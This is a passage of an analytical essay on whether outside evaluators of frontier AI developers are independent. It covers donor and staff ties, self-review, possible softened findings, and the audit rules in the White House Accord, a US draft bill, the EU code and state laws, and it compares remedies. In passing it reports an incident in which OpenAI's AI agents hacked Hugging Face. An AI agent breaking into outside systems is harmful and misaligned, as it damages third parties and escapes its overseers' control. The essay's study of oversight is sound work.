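Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI. Its current client list includes OpenAI for the original FrontierMath benchmark and, in 2026, for an audit of the benchmark's data and a program that checks solutions to open problems. In the same year, Epoch used the benchmark to evaluate a system for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Epoch now commits to disclosing both sponsorship and access to data, so readers can at least see that OpenAI helped pay for a test that is also used on its competitors' systems.

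### Donors, shareholders and former colleagues

An evaluator that refuses money from an AI developer can still receive it from the developer's shareholders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces much of the funding for AI safety to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, is an observer on its board and also funds safety organisations. The essay reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced any grant.

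Epoch's own records support the worry about concentrated funding. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million, or 96 per cent of the large donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Tallinn gave $600,000 directly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also backs, gave another $646,000.

The essay presents METR as having escaped this network, which is a little too generous. METR has a much wider range of donors, but it thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, so some of its money may come from an Anthropic investor.

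The essay's totals are less reliable than its account of who knows whom. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety research since 2017, then as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also calls a pledge of up to $37.8 billion by Anthropic's founders roughly seven times the $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as large.

Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which its two largest shareholders had invested, so evaluators whose donors have invested in Anthropic might also favour Anthropic. SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and gets most of its money from Tallinn, consistently ranks Anthropic first, though it has also downgraded Anthropic three times. Anthropic may simply have the best practices, and there are far too few ratings to tell whether that or favouritism explains its rank.

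Evaluators are also linked to developers through their staff. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, lists several examples in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI corporations*. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have held senior positions at AI developers or at Oxford. The adviser worries that evaluators share developers' blind spots, want to look reasonable to friends at the companies, and may hope to work there one day.

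One reader replied that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because few other people understand the work. METR similarly says that it needs to recruit researchers whom AI companies would also like to hire. This is a good reason to accept former employees of developers, but it does not reduce the bias that familiarity can cause.

METR has another conflict, which accountants call self-review. It helped invent the safety policies in which developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model gains certain abilities, and it was still helping companies develop them in late 2025, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). When it judges whether a developer has met such a commitment, it is partly assessing its own idea.

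Public funding frees an evaluator from depending on donors but makes it depend on a government with its own interests. The British government wants AI companies to invest and to work with it. AISI has described its partnership with Google DeepMind as part of a broader collaboration on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress". Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, so she works for an evaluator of companies whose investment her government wants. But a developer may be more reluctant to deny access to a government than to a charity.

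Evaluators also fund one another. AISI is among METR's donors, and AISI's parent department has paid Epoch for advice. If all three reached the same conclusion about a model, their findings would be somewhat less independent than they appear.

### Does an evaluation make a developer look safe?

The ControlAI adviser's main charge would hold even if every evaluator were honest. Testing protects the public only if someone stops a developer from building or releasing a dangerous model, and the adviser argues that no law does this. Outside tests also reassure people and draw talent away from campaigns for such a law. Worse, relying on them reverses the burden of proof, because in practice a small nonprofit has to show that a particular model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that its work will not cause a catastrophe.

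The adviser also complains that evaluators do developers' testing for free. This is true of METR, but Apollo and Epoch charge for their work.

Several readers disputed the rest. One pointed to laws that already regulate AI in the European Union, California and New York, and credited evaluators with helping to pass them. Another argued that legislators will find it easier to require tests if competent testers already exist. In the United States, drug manufacturers did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. Evaluators could be preparing for a similar change, though they would then need a plan in case it never comes.

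Evaluators claim less than their critics suggest. AISI states that its tests are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" METR made a similar disclaimer about GPT-4. Shorter labels spread further than these disclaimers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group", and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described METR and Redwood as "independent research firms". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* presents their work as a third-party assessment. Readers can't learn from these labels that OpenAI chose the dates or that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence.

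METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, its researchers could not run the main model, and training was out of scope. They gave OpenAI some good publicity by accepting these weaker terms, but if they had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's 37-page account, without METR's 91 pages.

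The charge that evaluators lend developers legitimacy is most persuasive for the early, secret tests, which gave developers a respectable name to cite and gave the public almost nothing. It is weaker for reports that publish unwelcome conclusions and the terms under which the evaluation was done. The adviser offers no example of a legislator who dropped a rule, or a developer who released a model, because an evaluation had reassured them. Such influence would be hard to trace, but the possibility of it is not enough to justify shutting evaluators down.

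### Has anyone softened a finding?

No documented case shows an AI evaluator changing a substantive finding to please a developer. The closest evidence is the footnote in the Hugging Face report, which discloses an effect on drafting and redaction but not on conclusions.

The ControlAI adviser reports that unnamed insiders cannot criticise AI companies in public without losing access to their models. METR's record contradicts the strongest version of this claim, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 and was working with Anthropic's private data again by August. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives some support to a weaker version. Staff may not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and they should avoid sweeping statements about developers outside official communications. They may still criticise a company's published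 policy. The rules exist to prevent leaks, and a developer would have good reason to refuse access to evaluators without them, but they also mean that the people who know most about a developer can seldom give their overall opinion of it.

The absence of known cases of softened reports is weak evidence that evaluators are honest. Suppose evaluators had published 20 reports and softened five of them, and outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of learning about each softened report. There would be a 77 per cent chance that outsiders had learned of none. Someone who initially thought this scenario and complete honesty were equally likely should be only about 56 per cent sure of honesty after hearing of no cases.

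METR's unwelcome findings are better evidence, because an evaluator that suppressed everything would not have published them, but they cannot show what METR left out. An evaluator can also agree not to ask a question, and then it has no answer to soften. The investigators' terms for the Hugging Face attack excluded, before they arrived, the question of whether it was part of a wider pattern, which was probably among the most important things to know about it.

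## What current rules require of AI auditors, and which remedies have evidence behind them

The six companies that promised the White House to hire outside auditors can still choose the auditor and decide which questions it asks. They made the promise in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

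### The Accord and its deadlines

The Accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from breaking into outside systems.
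2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the first three layers.

The third layer is weaker than it looks because the company sets the plans it is audited against. If a company planned three easy tests before each release and ran them, an honest auditor could give it a clean report. None of the four layers requires the auditor to publish anything.

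The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he wants AI firms to police themselves. Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks both support the Accord, but Amodei describes it as only "a start", while Sacks treats the job as already done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

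*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
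| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so a company may hire an auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor will check. An experienced auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. Companies with four weeks to find an auditor will probably choose one they already know.

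The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the word "aim", so a company could miss the board meeting without breaking its promise. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish and no penalty for a company that never hires one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord "nonbinding" but says the December meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems fair, since a public date at least lets journalists ask on 1 January who each company's auditor is.

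Professional auditors have complained that the Accord has no rules for them. Avani Desai, who runs the technology assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her example is an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

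Both firms sell such services, and strict rules on qualifications could bring them clients and shut out nonprofits such as METR. Auditors do fight for rules that create work for them. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that American accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, which they could lose if the SEC eases rules adopted after Enron's collapse. But the gaps Desai describes are real, whoever profits from filling them. Her proposed reforms are fairly mild, since they would still let the developer choose and pay its assessor. She would require minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews.

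### The American draft law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft with a much more detailed scheme. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the Secretary of Commerce, would license these auditors.

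An applicant for a licence would have to disclose where its money comes from and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The draft leaves the definition of independence to later regulations. That definition will be hard to write, because an organisation that audits only AI developers would earn all its fees from the industry it is supposed to be independent of.

The auditor would have to check whether a developer had followed its own procedures and judge whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will, in certain ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Whether safeguards are adequate is a better question than whether controls operate as intended, but it is much vaguer. It takes more judgement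 than most questions, and experts drift towards the side that hired them mainly on questions that need a lot of judgement.

Several provisions would strengthen the auditor's position. The developer must give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor's report must describe any serious limit on that access, and a lead partner must sign to confirm that the report leaves out nothing material. If the auditor thinks a developer's breach of the rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has seven days to alert the Attorney General. A separate section protects whistleblowers from dismissal and seems broad enough to cover an auditor's staff. An engineer who refused to go along with a false certificate, as one might have at TÜV SÜD, could then report it to the authorities and sue if fired.

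Other provisions work against these. The draft requires the centre to revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards. It also requires the auditor to report within seven days if new information shows that its earlier clean finding no longer holds. An auditor that discovered such a mistake would have to give the centre grounds to revoke its licence. Psychologists already expect auditors to be reluctant to question their past judgements, and this rule would make them more reluctant. An exception for auditors that promptly correct themselves would solve most of the problem.

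The draft also protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe happens. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because one disaster could bankrupt any auditor and few firms would take the work without it. But this protection sharply reduces L, the auditor's loss if someone discovers what it hid, which makes the collusion condition, B > q × L, easier to meet. The draft forbids auditors to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but its fines apply only to developers, so an auditor would mainly risk losing its licence.

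The public would learn little. The reports would go to the centre and to any state attorney general who asked for them, but would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The centre would publish periodic summaries of its findings across all developers, so a hospital choosing an AI system might learn that two of six developers had serious weaknesses, but not which two. Another clause bars governments from regulating a company using information that the company gives the centre. This seems to conflict with the centre's duty to refer violations to the Attorney General, and the sponsors would have to reconcile the two.

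The audit rules would expire after three years. Because the first audits could come a year after the law passed, there would be time for only four or five rounds. A new evaluator might hesitate to hire staff and learn a developer's systems for such a short period.

In late September the Accord's signatories still wrote that codifying their promises in law "may make sense" over time. Obernolte and Trahan wrote their draft for a Congress that ends in early January 2027, after which they will have to start again. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on the same day as the draft. The blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

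### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator early enough and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

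Unlike the American texts, the code also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs to a model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, a developer could learn the questions and prepare its next model for them, much as the SS prepared Theresienstadt. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, though a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

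California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, and to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. It does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely. The draft federal law would probably override parts of both, because it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how companies release and use them.

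| | Outside assessment | Who sees the findings | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promised, with no date for finishing | The company's board | None |
| American draft | Every six months | A federal centre and interested state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU code | Before release, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
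| California | Not required | The public, in the developer's own words | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Not required | The public, in the developer's own words | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In all five, a developer that has an outside assessment chooses the assessor. Experiments and factory records suggest that this arrangement causes much of the harm, but lawmakers have concentrated instead on whether audits happen and what auditors may see.

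### Eight remedies compared

Reformers of other industries have tried or proposed at least eight ways to make auditors more independent. The American draft includes some of them.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | In the American draft | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or levied fees | Payment dependence | No | Fairly good, but only in combination with others |
| Assignment by a third party | Payment dependence and shopping for a lenient auditor | No | Fairly good, with some support from the laboratory |
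| Back-checks | Invented or suppressed results | Partly | Good for measurements, poor for judgements |
| Oversight of auditors | Weak penalties | Yes | Poor if nobody can detect false reports |
| Rotation | Familiarity | No | Mixed |
| Ban on consulting | Extra fees and self-review | Left to later regulations | Mixed |
| Guaranteed access | Access dependence | Yes | Historical cases only |
| Right to publish | Access dependence and suppressed findings | No | Mostly theory |

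### Who chooses and who pays

In a pooled system, developers would pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. A public body would assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditor a fee fixed in advance. The Gujarat trial is the main reason to expect this to work, although it introduced assigned auditors and fixed fees together with back-checks.

Of the two, assignment probably matters more, since a pool alone would not stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. If someone else chose the auditor, the developer would have much less influence even if it paid the bill directly, because it could not reward the auditor with another contract.

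The American draft would create something close to such a system. The centre would license auditors and collect fees from large developers, though only to cover its own costs. Congress would need to let the centre pay auditors from these fees and require developers to accept the auditor it assigned.

If six developers each had two audits a year at $5 million per audit, the fund would need $60 million a year, less than the $100 million a year that the draft would authorise for the centre. The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle than the money. Gujarat's researchers could draw from many firms able to take the same readings, but very few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A random draw could assign a developer an auditor with the wrong skills, and limiting the draw to auditors with the right skills might leave only two candidates.

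Whoever assigns the auditors would also gain a lot of influence. The centre's duties under the draft include speeding up AI adoption and keeping the United States in the lead. An official with those goals might prefer auditors who seldom cause delays.

A developer could get part of the benefit without any new law by signing a three-year contract that it could not cancel and agreeing not to renew it. The auditor would then have no future fees from that developer to protect. Any of the six companies could do this before 31 December.

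### Checking the auditors

The draft would let the director of the centre order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is close to a back-check, but the developer would again hire the auditor, and the draft doesn't stop it from hiring the same one. The draft could easily require a different organisation.

Regulators would also have to decide whether to repeat a few audits in full or a small part of each. Suppose there are twelve audits a year, each with 50 separate tests, and in one of them the auditor has made up five results. If the regulator repeats two whole audits at random, it has about a 17 per cent chance of picking that one. If it instead repeats ten random tests from every audit, it has about a 69 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the five tests with made-up results. The second approach requires 120 repeated tests instead of 100, but is about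 four times as likely to catch the auditor.

This works only if the second auditor can test the same model. The draft would require developers and auditors to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but it does not expressly require developers to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested. Developers replace models often, so without that requirement the tested version might soon be unavailable. A second team would also need access to the developer's secrets, which raises the risk of a leak.

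A back-check can establish that a model completed 14 of 50 cyberattacks rather than four, but whether 14 is acceptable is a matter of judgement. For such judgements, a regulator could send the same evidence to several reviewers without telling them which developer it came from or who commissioned the review. No one seems to have tried this with frontier AI, and reviewers might be able to identify the developer from details of the model.

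Governments turn most readily to oversight of auditors, as Congress did after Enron. The draft's licensing scheme would regulate AI auditors roughly as the accounting regulator does accountants, and Desai also wants independent reviews of assessors' work. But in Gujarat, the threat of losing a licence did not stop auditors from filing false reports when nobody checked their readings. Licensing and back-checks are therefore much more effective when combined.

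Auditors would know that a regulator might also find it hard to close one of them down if only three or four were qualified, since developers could not then get the audits the law required.

### Rotation and consulting

Rotating auditors should reduce the leniency that seems to grow with familiarity in factory audits and credit ratings. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and a new auditor is most likely to miss something while it is still learning a developer's systems.

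Rotating the people who do the audit is cheaper than changing the organisation. The five-year limit for partners in American accounting firms would be far too long for AI, where the whole American scheme would expire after three years. A limit of one or two years for the lead evaluator might work better, though a small nonprofit may not have a second person with the right experience.

A ban on consulting would stop auditors from selling advice to the developers they audit. It would address both the extra fees and the problem of auditors reviewing their own work, as in Desai's example of an evaluator that helped design the controls. Studies of company auditors found no consistent harm from consulting, so the case for a ban is based more on appearances than on proven damage.

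In AI, the ban could exclude many of the people who understand frontier safety policies best, since they often helped to write them. It also would not remove self-review under the American draft, which requires the auditor to recommend corrections and then sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is good enough. An auditor might be slow to notice that its own recommendation had failed. A narrower rule could let one organisation advise a developer and require another to judge the result.

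### Access and publication

Guaranteed access is the only remedy that directly addresses the problem the ICRC had in Germany, but no experiment has tested it. The best evidence for it is that delegates could regularly inspect the prisoner-of-war camps that a treaty opened to them, though Germany's fear for its own captured men may have mattered as much as the treaty.

An auditor's right of access likewise depends on the penalty for refusing it. Under the American draft, refusal could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is nearly three-quarters of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but less than 1 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company might decide that protecting its secrets was worth paying the penalty.

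The draft's guarantee has a larger weakness: it gives access to whichever auditor the developer has hired, and the developer can hire a different one six months later. An auditor that used its rights fully might see everything once and not be rehired. Guaranteed access would protect a particular auditor only if someone other than the developer decided whether that auditor returned.

Readers also need to know how much access an auditor had. Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Labeling each audit with its level would not make the auditor more independent,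 but it would cost little and make it harder for a developer to present a brief look at one model as a full inspection.

A right to publish would let the auditor tell the public what it found without the developer's consent. METR has negotiated parts of this right, including the right to disclose that evidence is missing. The main support for making this right compulsory comes from the theory of ratings, which favours publishing every report a client orders.

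Developers object, with some reason, that a full report could help criminals or competitors. Company auditing has a workable compromise: investors never see the auditor's working papers, but they do see its opinion and whether it gave one. An AI auditor could publish a single page with its conclusion, the questions it was not allowed to ask and the access it did not get, and send the rest to the regulator. The public would then have the kind of statement that the ICRC's Commission for Political Prisoners had in mind in 1935. Publishing this page would cost almost nothing and, unlike the draft's confidential reports, would make the auditor's independence easier for outsiders to see.

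### The case for letting developers pay

Developers create the risk, so it seems right that they pay to have it checked. The Accord starts from a similar principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. If donors or taxpayers pay instead, they subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, and the amount of testing depends on their generosity. Fees grow with the industry and let evaluators offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, which compete for the same researchers.

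A developer can also sign a contract with an auditor in days, while the American draft allows up to a year before the first audit. Speed matters because models change so fast that a thorough report on last year's version may be of little use. Developers also know which evaluators understand their systems, and may show more to a firm they have chosen and bound to secrecy than to an unfamiliar one sent by the government.

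Audits sometimes suffer little when the audited party pays for them. Auditors of clothing and electronics factories recorded only 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, in a system where the brand usually controlled the arrangements. Public funding can bias audits too, because governments may want good news about companies whose investment they are courting.

The arguments about fairness and funding are persuasive, but they only support making developers pay, which a compulsory levy would do as well as a private contract. The only arguments for letting each developer choose its own auditor are speed, expertise and trust. A regulator could address much of that concern by assigning each developer an auditor for two years at a time and arranging security clearance and access in advance, so that the auditor didn't have to start from nothing when a new model was ready.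 The drawback is that the auditor and the developer's staff would have two years to get to know each other.

Desai warns that if audits are too expensive for small developers, there will be gaps in the market. The American draft spares companies with revenue of $500 million or less this expense by exempting them from audits, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. A levy proportional to revenue could pay for audits of small developers too. If they had to hire their own auditors, they would have an incentive to look for the cheapest.
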